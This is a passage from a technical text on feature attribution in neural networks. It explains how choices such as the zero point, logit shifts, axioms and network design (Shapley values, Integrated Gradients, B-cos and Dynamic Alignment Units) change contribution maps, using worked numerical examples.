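In a graph, a node's attributes often mean different things. Groß and colleagues converted handwritten digits into graphs in which each node is a small patch of the image, with its brightness and its position as attributes. Their maps show contributions in the corners of the image, where there is no ink. These come from the position attributes. Someone who sees only the total for each node could conclude that the classifier detects something in the empty background.

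Some features are present in every input and behave much like a bias. Wang and colleagues' text classifiers add special marker tokens to every text, and these tokens also receive contributions. On a hate speech dataset where about 60% of the examples were labeled positive, one version of the classifier gave the markers unusually large contributions and predicted the positive label too often. Wang and colleagues conclude that this version had fitted the proportion of positive labels instead of the content of the texts.

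An image transformer adds a learned list of numbers to each patch to indicate its position. Böhle and colleagues compute contributions only for the image itself, so the part of the logit that comes from these position numbers is missing from the map, like the bias remainder in the previous section.

### The choice of zero

Contributions count from zero, and whoever encodes the data decides where zero lies. Suppose a model uses a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius to calculate a score for infection:

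score = 0.5 × T − 17

At 38 °C, the contribution is 19 and the score is 2. To use the same model with a Fahrenheit thermometer, we divide the weight by 1.8 and change the bias to about −25.9. The patient's temperature is now 100.4 °F and its contribution is 27.9, but the score is still 2 because the bias fell by as much as the contribution rose.

| Temperature feature | Value | Weight | Contribution | Bias | Score |
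|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees Celsius | 38 | 0.5 | 19 | −17 | 2 |
| Degrees Fahrenheit | 100.4 | 0.278 | 27.9 | −25.9 | 2 |
| Kelvin | 311.15 | 0.5 | 155.6 | −153.6 | 2 |
| Degrees Celsius above 37 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Degrees Celsius above 40 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The size of a degree doesn't affect the contribution. Measuring in thousandths of a degree Celsius would multiply the value by 1,000 and divide the weight by 1,000, leaving the contribution at 19. The extra 8.9 in Fahrenheit comes entirely from its zero being 32 Fahrenheit degrees below zero Celsius. Moving zero can also reverse the sign, as in the last row, where a fever of 38 °C counts against infection because it is below the new zero of 40 °C.

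A temperature of 39 °C contributes 0.5 more than one of 38 °C in every row of the table, so the comparison between two patients does not depend on the choice of zero. For a single patient, a doctor would probably find the fourth row most useful, because it measures the temperature relative to a normal one.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, make the same argument for neural networks. They add a fixed list of numbers m to every input and change the bias of each unit in the first layer from b to b − w·m. The unit then computes

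w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is what it computed before. The rest of the network receives the same numbers, so its predictions and slopes do not change. But Gradient × Input now multiplies the slopes by x + m instead of x, and every entry changes by the slope times the shift.

Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. In the original encoding, the background was 0 and the pen strokes were up to 1, so only the strokes could contribute. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the background −1 and full strokes 0. Full strokes then contributed nothing and the background could contribute, although the network for the shifted images classified every digit the same way as the original network.

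Kindermans and colleagues propose input invariance, which requires that such a shift leave the explanation unchanged. The slopes alone satisfy it, but Gradient × Input does not. Integrated Gradients satisfies it if the baseline moves with the data. For example, the darkest value in the dataset works as a baseline when every pixel shifts by the same amount. This baseline failed when they shifted the pixels by a checkered pattern. They also calculated a shift that would make a drawing of a cat appear in the map of a digit. This is easy because, wherever the slope is not zero, dividing the desired entry by the slope gives the pixel value that produces it.

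Kindermans and colleagues take these results as evidence that the methods are unreliable. Each map is arguably correct for its own zero, just as 19 and 27.9 are for the patient with a fever. But this answers their criticism only if the user knows where zero lies, which a heatmap by itself doesn't show.

The argument also works only if the network has a bias that can absorb the shift. In a network without biases, shifting the data usually changes the predictions as well as the map. The designers then have to decide before training which input value counts as zero, and their choice can affect what the network learns.

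### Black pixels

Computers usually store a pixel as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. Black is (0, 0, 0), so a black pixel contributes zero whatever its weights are. A classifier could use the black on a goldfinch's wings to distinguish the bird from a canary, but those pixels would still be blank in the contribution map.

Böhle and colleagues were also concerned about the effect on training. The output of a unit in their networks can never exceed the length of its input, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values. Training rewards large outputs for the right class. Bright pixels can produce larger outputs than dark ones, so the networks would prefer bright patterns. To counteract this, they added the negative of the image as three further colour channels:

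[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]

Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so both can contribute. Böhle and colleagues (2022) give a second reason for this encoding. In the ordinary encoding, a nearly black pixel of (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as a bright red one of (1, 0, 0). Their training method makes the weights match the input's direction but not its length, so the weights would not show whether the network had learned red or black. With six channels, the values always sum to 3, so every colour has its own direction. Groß and colleagues use the same idea for greyscale images, encoding each patch as s and 1 − s.

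The code still gives some preference to extreme colours. The six numbers, taken as a vector, have length √3 (about 1.73) for black, white and pure colours such as red, but only √1.5 (about 1.22) for a medium grey, and the limit on a unit's output depends on this length.

The meaning of an entry also remains partly arbitrary. If w is the weight of the red channel and w′ the weight of its negative, the two together contribute

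w × r + w′ × (1 − r) = (w − w′) × r + w′

The last term does not depend on the pixel's colour, so a network without biases can still build a constant from its inputs, and the map includes this constant in the pixel's contribution. If w and w′ are 3 and 1, full red contributes 3 and no red contributes 1. If they are 1 and −1, full red contributes 1 and no red contributes −1. The difference is 2 in both cases, but the absence of red counts for the class in the first case and against it in the second.

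If we added 2 to both weights at one pixel of a linear classifier and subtracted 2 from both weights at another, the logit would stay the same for every image, but the contributions of both pixels would change. The six-channel code thus removes the fixed rule that black contributes nothing, but what each colour contributes at each position depends on training.

Some six-channel networks still encode one colour as all zeros, namely the dataset's average colour. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts ordinary image classifiers into B-cos networks, which a later section explains. Ordinary classifiers expect each colour channel to be normalised by subtracting the dataset's average for that channel and dividing by its spread. Normalising 1 − r gives exactly the negative of the normalised r, so the conversion can give half of the original weight to each colour channel and minus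 half to its negative. For a weight of 0.8 and a normalised red value of 1.5, the original contribution is 1.2, and the new one is 0.4 × 1.5 + (−0.4) × (−1.5), which is also 1.2.

This lets us reuse an existing classifier without changing its output. But a pixel of exactly average colour now has the value zero in all six channels, so it contributes nothing, like a black pixel in the ordinary encoding.

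### Changing every logit but no probability

The sum of a map is one logit, but a softmax classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show that one can change a model's maps at will. Let fᵢ(x) be the logit of class i, and add the same function g(x) to all the logits. The probability of class i becomes

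exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

because exp(g) is a factor of both the numerator and the denominator. The probabilities stay the same for every input, and so does the training loss. But the slope of each logit changes by the slope of g, and g can be any function.

Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes goldfinches from canaries by the amounts of yellow, black and green in a photograph. In one photograph, these amounts are 2, 1 and 3. The weights are 2, 3 and 0 for "goldfinch" and 2, −1 and 0 for "canary". We then add twice the amount of green to both logits.

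| Map | Yellow | Black | Green | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Canary | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Goldfinch minus canary | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Goldfinch, after the addition | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Canary, after the addition | 4 | −1 | 6 | 9 |
| Goldfinch minus canary, after the addition | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The probability of "goldfinch" stays at 98.2%, but green, which probably comes from leaves in the background, goes from contributing nothing to "goldfinch" to contributing the most. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their slopes are "meaningless on their own".

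The slopes of trained networks often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also measures how typical the image is of its class. One can read exp(fᵢ(x)) as proportional to the probability of encountering image x together with label i. Adding g then changes how probable each image is under the model, but not which label is most probable for it. To test this, they trained networks to match the real distribution of images more closely, and the slopes became more structured and informative. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. The map of a single logit may therefore partly show what makes the image a typical photograph of a bird, and not only what makes the bird a goldfinch.

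Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, found that the problem affects maps in practice. They took pretrained image networks, froze their weights, and trained only a new last layer, called a probe, to classify images. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which depends on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same list of numbers to the weights of every class shifts all the logits equally, which leaves those probabilities unchanged, so infinitely many probes have the same loss.

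Gairola and colleagues built two such probes and compared their maps for the class "bighorn" on a mosaic of photographs. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. The photograph of the bighorn received 65.7% of the positive contributions for one probe and 11.9% for the other, even though both probes give the same predictions for every image.

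Binary cross-entropy is an alternative loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question with its own sigmoid. Raising all the logits together would then raise the probabilities of the wrong classes and increase the loss, so training determines each logit individually. With this loss, the average share of positive LRP contributions on the correct photograph rose from 52% to 92% for a network pretrained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. For CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, it rose from 19% to 51%. Changing the loss altered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points in the three image transformers that Gairola and colleagues tested.

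Gradient × Input scores improved consistently only for B-cos networks. Gairola and colleagues attribute this to the noisy slopes of ordinary networks. A higher score also means only that the map better matches the object's position. The maps of the two "bighorn" probes may describe their respective logits equally well, but one logit contains more material that doesn't affect the classification.

### Why this class and not that one

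Subtracting one class's map from another's removes any function that both logits share. If s_a and s_b are the two maps and s_g is the map of the added function, then

(s_a + s_g) − (s_b + s_g) = s_a − s_b

This works as long as the map of a sum is the sum of the maps, which is true of Gradient × Input. The difference map splits f_a − f_b, which equals log(p_a / p_b), the log odds of class a against class b. The model's probabilities determine this difference but not the individual logits. In the example, the entry of 4 for black multiplies the odds of "goldfinch" against "canary" by e⁴, or about 55.

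The difference map also answers the question "Why P, rather than Q?", which *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes from "Why P?". Yellow contributes 4 to "goldfinch", the largest entry in the original map, so it reasonably explains why the logit is high. But it contributes just as much to "canary", so it is no reason to prefer one class to the other.

Böhle and colleagues computed difference maps for photographs on which their classifier was undecided between two classes. Some regions favoured one class and some the other, so the maps gave an understandable reason for the uncertainty.

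Difference maps still depend on where each feature's zero is. If a feature has different weights for the two classes, shifting it changes its entry in the difference map too. A positive entry is also ambiguous, because it can come from evidence for the first class or against the second. The 4 for black is a contribution of 3 to "goldfinch" minus a contribution of −1 to "canary", and only the separate maps show this. The user also has to choose the second class, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 candidates.

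Explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit avoids this choice. The slope of the probability p_t of class t is

p_t × (slope of f_t − Σⱼ pⱼ × slope of fⱼ)

The bracket compares class t with an average of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities, so the most likely competitors count most. The same function added to every logit also cancels here. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes this weighted contrast as the main benefit of starting the backward pass at the probability.

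However, multiplying these slopes by the features does not split the probability. In the goldfinch example, the entries are 0, about 0.07 and 0, but the probability is 0.98. The entries are so small because the model is nearly certain, and the softmax function is almost flat there. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), attribution papers often don't distinguish explaining logits from explaining probabilities, and the performance of gradient-based methods varies considerably between the two.

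## Why many different maps are exact for the same model

Exactness imposes only one equation: the contributions must sum to the output. A photograph with 150,000 colour values has 150,000 contributions, and one equation cannot determine them all. Freezing, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients each give one of infinitely many solutions, so a map needs some justification beyond exactness.

### An exact map that explains nothing

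Any output of any model splits exactly as follows:

contribution of feature i = f(x) × xᵢ² / ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input, so ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared feature values and the fractions xᵢ²/‖x‖² sum to 1. This squared-value split uses only the input and the model's output. Suppose a model computes 3x₂ and ignores x₁. At (2, 1) the output is 3, and the split gives x₁ a contribution of 2.4 and x₂ a contribution of 0.6.

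The split even meets the definition of dynamic linearity, with weights w(x) = f(x)x / ‖x‖². These weights are a multiple of the input, so a picture of them would look like the photograph the model is classifying. A map can therefore be exact, with weights that look sensible, and still contain no information about how the model works.

Exactness is a useful check on a map's arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, for example to estimate an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. But many different maps can be exact for the same model. If one list of weights is exact, adding any list v with v · x = 0 gives another exact list. At (2, 1), one such v is (1, −2), because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Adding it moves 2 units of credit from x₂ to x₁, and adding half of it moves 1. With n nonzero features, n − 1 of the contributions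 can take any values, and the last can be chosen to make the sum exact.

### Credit for a product

A linear classifier's formula has one term per feature, so the obvious split assigns each term to its feature. The product x₁x₂ can be split in several ways because it has no separate term for each feature. At (2, 3), it equals 6. If x₂ is treated as the weight on x₁, then x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes 0. If x₁ is treated as the weight on x₂, the contributions are 0 and 6. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 3 and 3. All three splits are exact at every input.

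Equal shares seem fair here, but the fair split is less clear for x₁²x₂. At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients from zero gives two thirds of the output to x₁ and one third to x₂, because x₁ appears twice as a factor. Shapley values, explained below, give each feature half, because the output is zero unless both are present.

Trained networks contain many products. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) freezes the gate in Llama 3's gated activations, which gives all the credit to the other factor. Freezing that other factor and the sigmoid inside the gate would be just as exact, but would credit the features that opened the gate.

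### Four exact maps of one function

The following function is what a B-cos unit, the subject of the next section, computes when w · x is positive:

f(x) = (w · x)² / ‖x‖, with w = (0.6, 0.8)

At x = (2, 1), w · x is 2 and ‖x‖ is √5, or about 2.236. The output is 4 / 2.236 = 1.789.

To get a map by freezing, we write the function as (w · x)/‖x‖ times w · x and hold the fraction constant at 0.894. The weights are then 0.894 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.537, 0.716), and the contributions are 1.073 and 0.716.

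Gradient × Input uses the true slopes, (0.358, 1.073), which give contributions of 0.716 and 1.073. Doubling the input doubles the output, so Integrated Gradients from zero gives the same map. The contributions are the same two numbers as before in reverse order. That match is a coincidence of the values chosen, but the features' ranking did change.

The reason is that the input appears in the formula three times, twice in w · x and once in ‖x‖. Freezing credits the features for one of the w · x factors. The slopes credit them for both, but also subtract something for the length, because a larger feature makes the input longer and so lowers the output:

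2 × (1.073, 0.716) − (1.431, 0.358) = (0.716, 1.073)

The subtracted list is the squared-value split. The larger feature, x₁, accounts for four fifths of the squared length, so its entry is reduced the most.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. To apply them to a model, we start from a baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes each time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes in the output over all possible orders. With a baseline of zero, the output is 0.72 when only x₁ has its actual value and 0.64 when only x₂ does.

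| Order | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0.720 | 1.069 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1.149 | 0.640 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.934 | 0.854 |

The four maps of this one output are therefore:

| Rule | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-value split | 1.431 | 0.358 | 80% |
| Freezing (w · x)/‖x‖ | 1.073 | 0.716 | 60% |
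| Shapley values, baseline zero | 0.934 | 0.854 | 52% |
| Gradient × Input; Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.716 | 1.073 | 40% |

Methods also disagree on real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Koenen and Wright reproduced such disagreement on a dataset of criminal defendants. They argue that most of it comes from how the methods measure an effect, not from their quality.

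Sarpong and Commey trace the differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose that authors report these choices with the heatmap.

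Even the term "Shapley value" covers several maps, because an absent feature can take a fixed baseline value, values drawn from the dataset without regard to the features present, or values that are likely given those features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the last two methods agree only if the features are independent. For an image with 10,000 features, a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are far too many orders to try them all, so programs have to approximate the average over all orders.

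### Keeping the interaction separate

In the worked function, x₁ alone produces 0.72 and x₂ alone produces 0.64. The remaining 0.429 appears only when both are present. Shapley values give half of this interaction to each feature, so x₁ gets 0.934 and x₂ gets 0.854. We could also report 0.72, 0.64 and a separate interaction of 0.429. That map is also exact, but it has one more entry than there are features.

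*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) takes this approach with trained networks. It splits a prediction into a bias, one function for each feature, and an interaction residual. Each function is a curve that shows the feature's contribution across its whole range of values, not just for one input.

The method for finding the curves relies on a network's output being linear in the activations of its second-to-last layer. It runs the network on a sample of inputs with every feature except one set to zero, and then again with only that feature set to zero. It then fits the model's predictions to the second-to-last layer's activations from both runs. Each feature receives the part of the predictions that its own activations can account for and the activations of the other features cannot. This technique, called oblique projection, avoids counting overlapping parts twice.

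Caicedo and colleagues prove that their split is unique for a given network, sample and baseline, provided that the patterns from one feature do not overlap with those from the rest. If they do overlap, the calculation returns the smallest solution. The proof doesn't rule out other correct splits, and Caicedo and colleagues say that other methods give different results because those methods define "contribution" differently.

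One test of NObSP used a network trained to predict |x₁| + x₂³ + e^x₃ + sin(2x₄), with a fifth feature that had no effect. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery of the true curves, NObSP scored 0.989, KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored 0.966, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.922. But the true function has no interactions, so the test doesn't show how well NObSP separates the curves from interactions.

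### How one word directs attention to another

Attention in a transformer also multiplies two quantities, each token's value and its attention weight. Suppose a sentence mentions Anna and Ben and then continues with "she". At "she", the model gives "Anna" an attention weight of 0.75 and "Ben" 0.25. If, at a weight of 1, the value of "Anna" would add 4 to some logit and the value of "Ben" would add 0, this step adds 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3 to the logit.

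If the attention weights are frozen, "Anna" receives all 3 units. The word "she" receives nothing for directing attention to "Anna", even though replacing "she" with "he" would reverse the two weights, and the step would then add only 1.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Only AttnLRP sends credit through the attention weights. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), AttnLRP divides the credit for a product equally between its factors. In the example, 1.5 units go to the value of "Anna" and 1.5 to the attention weight, which passes part of its share to the query from "she" and the key from "Anna". Some credit can be lost at the softmax function, because its outputs are nonzero even when all its inputs are zero. *A Close Look*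 compares this to a bias.

Another option is to differentiate the softmax, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does. The slope with respect to the score that "she" gives to a token is

attention weight × (worth of that token's value − worth of the weighted average)

The slope is 0.75 × (4 − 3) = 0.75 for "Anna" and 0.25 × (0 − 3) = −0.75 for "Ben". The slopes show which scores matter, but they don't determine how to divide the 3 units between the scores and the values.

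*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention pattern separately, through interactions between features inside the model, and adds the result to a graph of the computation. This distinguishes why the model attended to "Anna" from what information it took from that name.

### Choosing by axioms

One response to so much freedom is to list properties that every good map should have, called axioms, and look for a method that satisfies them all. Besides exactness, Sundararajan and colleagues require the following:

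- A feature receives zero if the model's output never depends on it.
- If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps (linearity).
- Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same map (implementation invariance).

The requirement about irrelevant features rules out the squared-value split. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that only path methods satisfy the axioms. These methods add up the slopes along some path from the baseline to the input, and every path gives an exact map. They choose the straight line, which gives Integrated Gradients, because it treats features with the same role and values equally.

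Other researchers later found counterexamples to both steps. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with additional axioms. In one version, they consider only paths on which no feature reverses direction, and require that the contributions stay the same when the measurement scale changes, such as when both the input and the baseline are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Among these paths, only the straight line satisfies both this requirement and equal treatment.

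This approach is appealing because its assumptions are explicit and its conclusion doesn't depend on a particular dataset. But this version compares only methods that use a single path. Shapley values also satisfy the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues, but they average over many paths, each of which changes one feature at a time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give versions that are not limited to single paths, but these exclude Shapley values by adding axioms, so a user still has to choose between sets of axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the line. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these results "seems somewhat subjective". In the worked function, the choice also determines which feature ranks higher.

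*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds another exact map. It groups each feature's direct and indirect contributions along causal paths, and the totals still sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) computes the straight-line method, which economists call Aumann–Shapley, more accurately. For the graph networks in this paper, eight evaluation points reduce the error in the sum to rounding error, but a more accurate integral does not help to choose between paths.

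In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) make the opposite complaint, that the axioms are too restrictive. They show that exactness and zero credit for irrelevant features determine the map of any function of a single feature. If the method is also linear, the map of any smooth function is the function's slopes at a chosen point times the distance from the baseline, plus the map of a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder's map can be no larger than a constant times the function's greatest curvature. They conclude that faults of Gradient × Input, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms.

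This limit is informative only if the curvature is small. The curvature of the function in the worked example grows without bound near the zero input, which is why Shapley values and Gradient × Input can rank its features differently. ReLU networks have sharp corners, and a close smooth approximation of a corner is also highly curved.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and give up exactness. They approximate a model by a sum of boxes, functions that are constant inside a rectangular region and zero outside it. They choose a rule for assigning credit in one box, then add up the results for all the boxes. Under one natural rule, a feature's contribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range. For x₁x₂ at (0.8, 0.5), with both features between 0 and 1, this gives 0.4 and 0.25, which sum to 0.65 although the output is 0.4. The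 user still has to choose and justify the rule for a single box.

A more basic objection is that the axioms may not help answer the questions people ask. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are exact relative to a baseline and satisfy a form of linearity. These include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods for computing Shapley values. For a function of one feature, such methods must give that feature a contribution of f(x) − f(baseline). Suppose two models both output 0 at the baseline of x = 0 and 1 at the actual value of x = 2. The first rises steadily, while the second climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls to 1. The contribution is 1 in both models, but a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

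Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, a user with only such a map cannot be sure of beating random guessing when judging whether the output rises or falls with a feature, or depends on it at all near the input. This is a worst case over all models that the network could represent, but they also found failures in experiments on eight datasets. The methods work for linear models. The maps can still correctly account for the difference from the baseline, but satisfying the axioms is no reason to expect them to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs.

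### Weights that change slowly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start with the formula f(x) = θ(x) · x, where a network computes the weights θ(x) from the input x. They note that without constraints, such a model is "surely no more interpretable" than any other deep network. They therefore require the weights to change slowly as x changes, so that similar inputs have similar explanations and a user can read the weights as those of a linear model that holds for nearby inputs.

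To train such a network, they add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = ‖slopes of f at x − θ(x)‖

The slopes of θ(x) · x equal θ(x) plus a term that comes from the weights changing with x. The penalty measures this second term, which would be zero if the weights were constant. For the worked function at (2, 1), the penalty is 0 for the weights behind Gradient × Input, 0.24 for those behind the Shapley values, 0.4 for the frozen weights, and 0.8 for those behind the squared-value split. If the penalty were zero at every input, the contributions would be the same as those of Gradient × Input.

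Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also replace pixels with a small number of learned concepts, because pixel-based explanations tend to be noisy. Each contribution is then a concept's strength times its weight. In a network for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and the user could examine the training images in which it was strongest.

The rule helps in practice because an explanation that changes completely after a tiny change to the input is hard to use. But its formal definition allows a different limit at each input on how fast the weights can change, and any smooth weights satisfy it, including those of the squared-value split for a smooth model at any nonzero input. Which map is selected therefore depends on the penalty, and the designers must decide how strong to make it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe this as a trade-off between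 performance and stability.

When the concepts are learned, the definition limits how fast the weights change with the concepts, not with the pixels. A small change to an image could still alter the explanation if it altered the concepts. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) describes a search for small input changes that significantly change the explanation but not the output. Self-explaining models also require training a new network, so they cannot determine which map is right for an existing one.

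### Exact or constant, but not both

A ReLU network applies a single linear formula within each region of its input space, so one might want its map to stay constant within each region. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence and prove that, in general, no map of a piecewise linear model can have this property and be exact.

If exactness means that the entries sum to the output, an exact map usually can't stay constant within a region, because the output changes there. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result with a looser definition of exactness, which only requires that the output can be recovered from the map and the input together. The weights of a linear classifier without a bias meet this definition, because multiplying them by the features and adding the products gives the output.

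The proof counts numbers. With D features, the formula for one region has D weights and a constant, or D + 1 numbers in all. A map has only D entries, so different formulas must share the same map. For example, 3x₁ − x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 both have the weights (3, −1), but at (2, 1) their outputs are 5 and 4. Someone who knows only the weights and the input cannot tell which output is correct. Filling the D entries in some other way creates the same problem for other pairs of formulas. (Strictly, the count assumes that the map varies continuously with the formula, since otherwise one could interleave the digits of two numbers and store them as one.)

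Srinivas and Fleuret mention two exceptions. In a ReLU network without biases, the constant is always zero, so D numbers are enough. If the input and the baseline lie in the same region, the constant cancels when we subtract the baseline output.

A function of two features illustrates the conflict. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

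| Input | Slopes | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

All three inputs lie in the same region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Yet Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ higher at (1.5, 1.5), the two features equally at (2, 2), and x₁ higher at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret consider this counter-intuitive.

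Their function jumps to zero when only one feature is above 1, which no ReLU network can do, but the example doesn't depend on the jump. For positive features, a ReLU network can compute

x₁ + 3x₂ + 2relu(x₁ − 1) − 2relu(x₂ − 1)

which matches their function in both nonzero regions and gives the same contributions at all three inputs. Here each feature has its own terms, and Integrated Gradients simply gives their total. At x₁ = 4, this is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The changing ranks are therefore correct for the whole distance from zero, just as the constant slopes are correct for a small change at the input. The full-gradient identity of Srinivas and Fleuret avoids the conflict only by adding entries for the biases.

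### Reading the split off the computation

The remaining option is to follow the network's own calculation. If a layer multiplies its input by a factor it has just computed, that factor becomes part of the weight, as (w · x)/‖x‖ did in the worked function. This takes one backward pass and needs no path or average over orders. In a bias-free ReLU network, the choice of method matters little because the result equals both Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients from zero.

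Implementation invariance is the main objection. Multiplying out the square in the worked function gives

(w · x)² = 0.36x₁² + 0.96x₁x₂ + 0.64x₂²

A network could compute this as x₁ × (0.36x₁ + 0.96x₂) + x₂ × (0.64x₂) and then divide by ‖x‖, which would not change the output for any input. But freezing the bracketed factors and ‖x‖ gives contributions of 1.503 and 0.286 at (2, 1), instead of 1.073 and 0.716, because the whole x₁x₂ term is now assigned to x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences undesirable, since training could produce either of two equivalent networks by chance.

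Whether this is a fault depends on what the map is supposed to explain. A map of the function should be the same for any two networks with identical outputs, but a map of how a particular network calculated its output may reasonably differ between them. Even then, someone must decide which factor of a product to freeze, and in an existing network there is often no reason to prefer one. Designers can make that decision before training and then choose layers that push the resulting weights towards the patterns in the input, as in B-cos networks.

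## Training a network so that its weights match the input

Every model has infinitely many exact maps, so exactness alone does not make a map informative. Since 2021, some researchers have therefore built networks whose dynamic weights tend to resemble the input they multiply. They measure this resemblance by weight-input alignment, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a well-aligned network, the weights for "goldfinch" should look like the goldfinch in the photograph. Groß and colleagues argue that this resemblance makes the split meaningful as well as exact.

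Alignment is informative only if the network has a limited set of patterns, so that its weights can match some inputs and not others. Without this limit, weights can point exactly along the input and still contain no information about the model, as in the squared-value split of the previous section.

### Dynamic Alignment Units

In 2021, Böhle and colleagues built image classifiers, called CoDA-Nets, from a component that computes its weights from the input and then applies them to the same input. This Dynamic Alignment Unit has the formula

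w(x) = g(ABx + b)

output = w(x) · x

A and B are trained matrices, and b is a trained vector. The split stays exact because b is part of the weights that the unit multiplies by the input, not a bias added to the output. The function g rescales a vector so that its length is at most 1. One version always makes the length exactly 1, and another, called squashing, makes short vectors even shorter.

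A weighted sum equals the length of the weights times the length of the input times the cosine between them. Therefore

output = ‖w(x)‖ × ‖x‖ × cos ≤ ‖x‖

A Dynamic Alignment Unit comes close to its maximum output only if its weights point along the input. Unlike an ordinary unit, it cannot double its output by doubling its weights.

The matrix B condenses the input into r numbers, and A expands them into one number per feature. The rank r limits how many patterns the unit can store. In an example with two features, b is zero and g scales the weight vector to a length of exactly 1. With a rank of 2, AB can be the identity matrix, and the weights are then x/‖x‖ for every input. At (2, 1), the output reaches its maximum of 2.236, with contributions of 1.789 and 0.447. These contributions are again proportional to the squared feature values, but the unit doesn't detect any particular pattern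 because its weights align with every input.

With a rank of 1, the unit can store only one pattern, such as (0.6, 0.8). For the input (2, 1), its weights are (0.6, 0.8) and its output is 2, with contributions of 1.2 and 0.8. It reaches its maximum only for inputs that point along the pattern, such as (3, 4).

Böhle and colleagues demonstrated this by training a unit of rank 3 to maximise its average output over 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. After training, the eigenvectors of the matrix AB, the directions it stretches without turning, were the three digits without the noise. The noise differed from copy to copy, so storing it would not have raised the average output.

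In a classifier, the training loss has to reward large outputs. Böhle and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which raises the logit of the right class and lowers the others. This loss saturates. At a logit of 10, the probability of the right class is already 99.995%, so better alignment barely lowers the loss. They therefore divided the output by the large constant described earlier, called the temperature T. The network's maximum output before division stays the same, so its weights have to align more closely with the input to produce a large logit.

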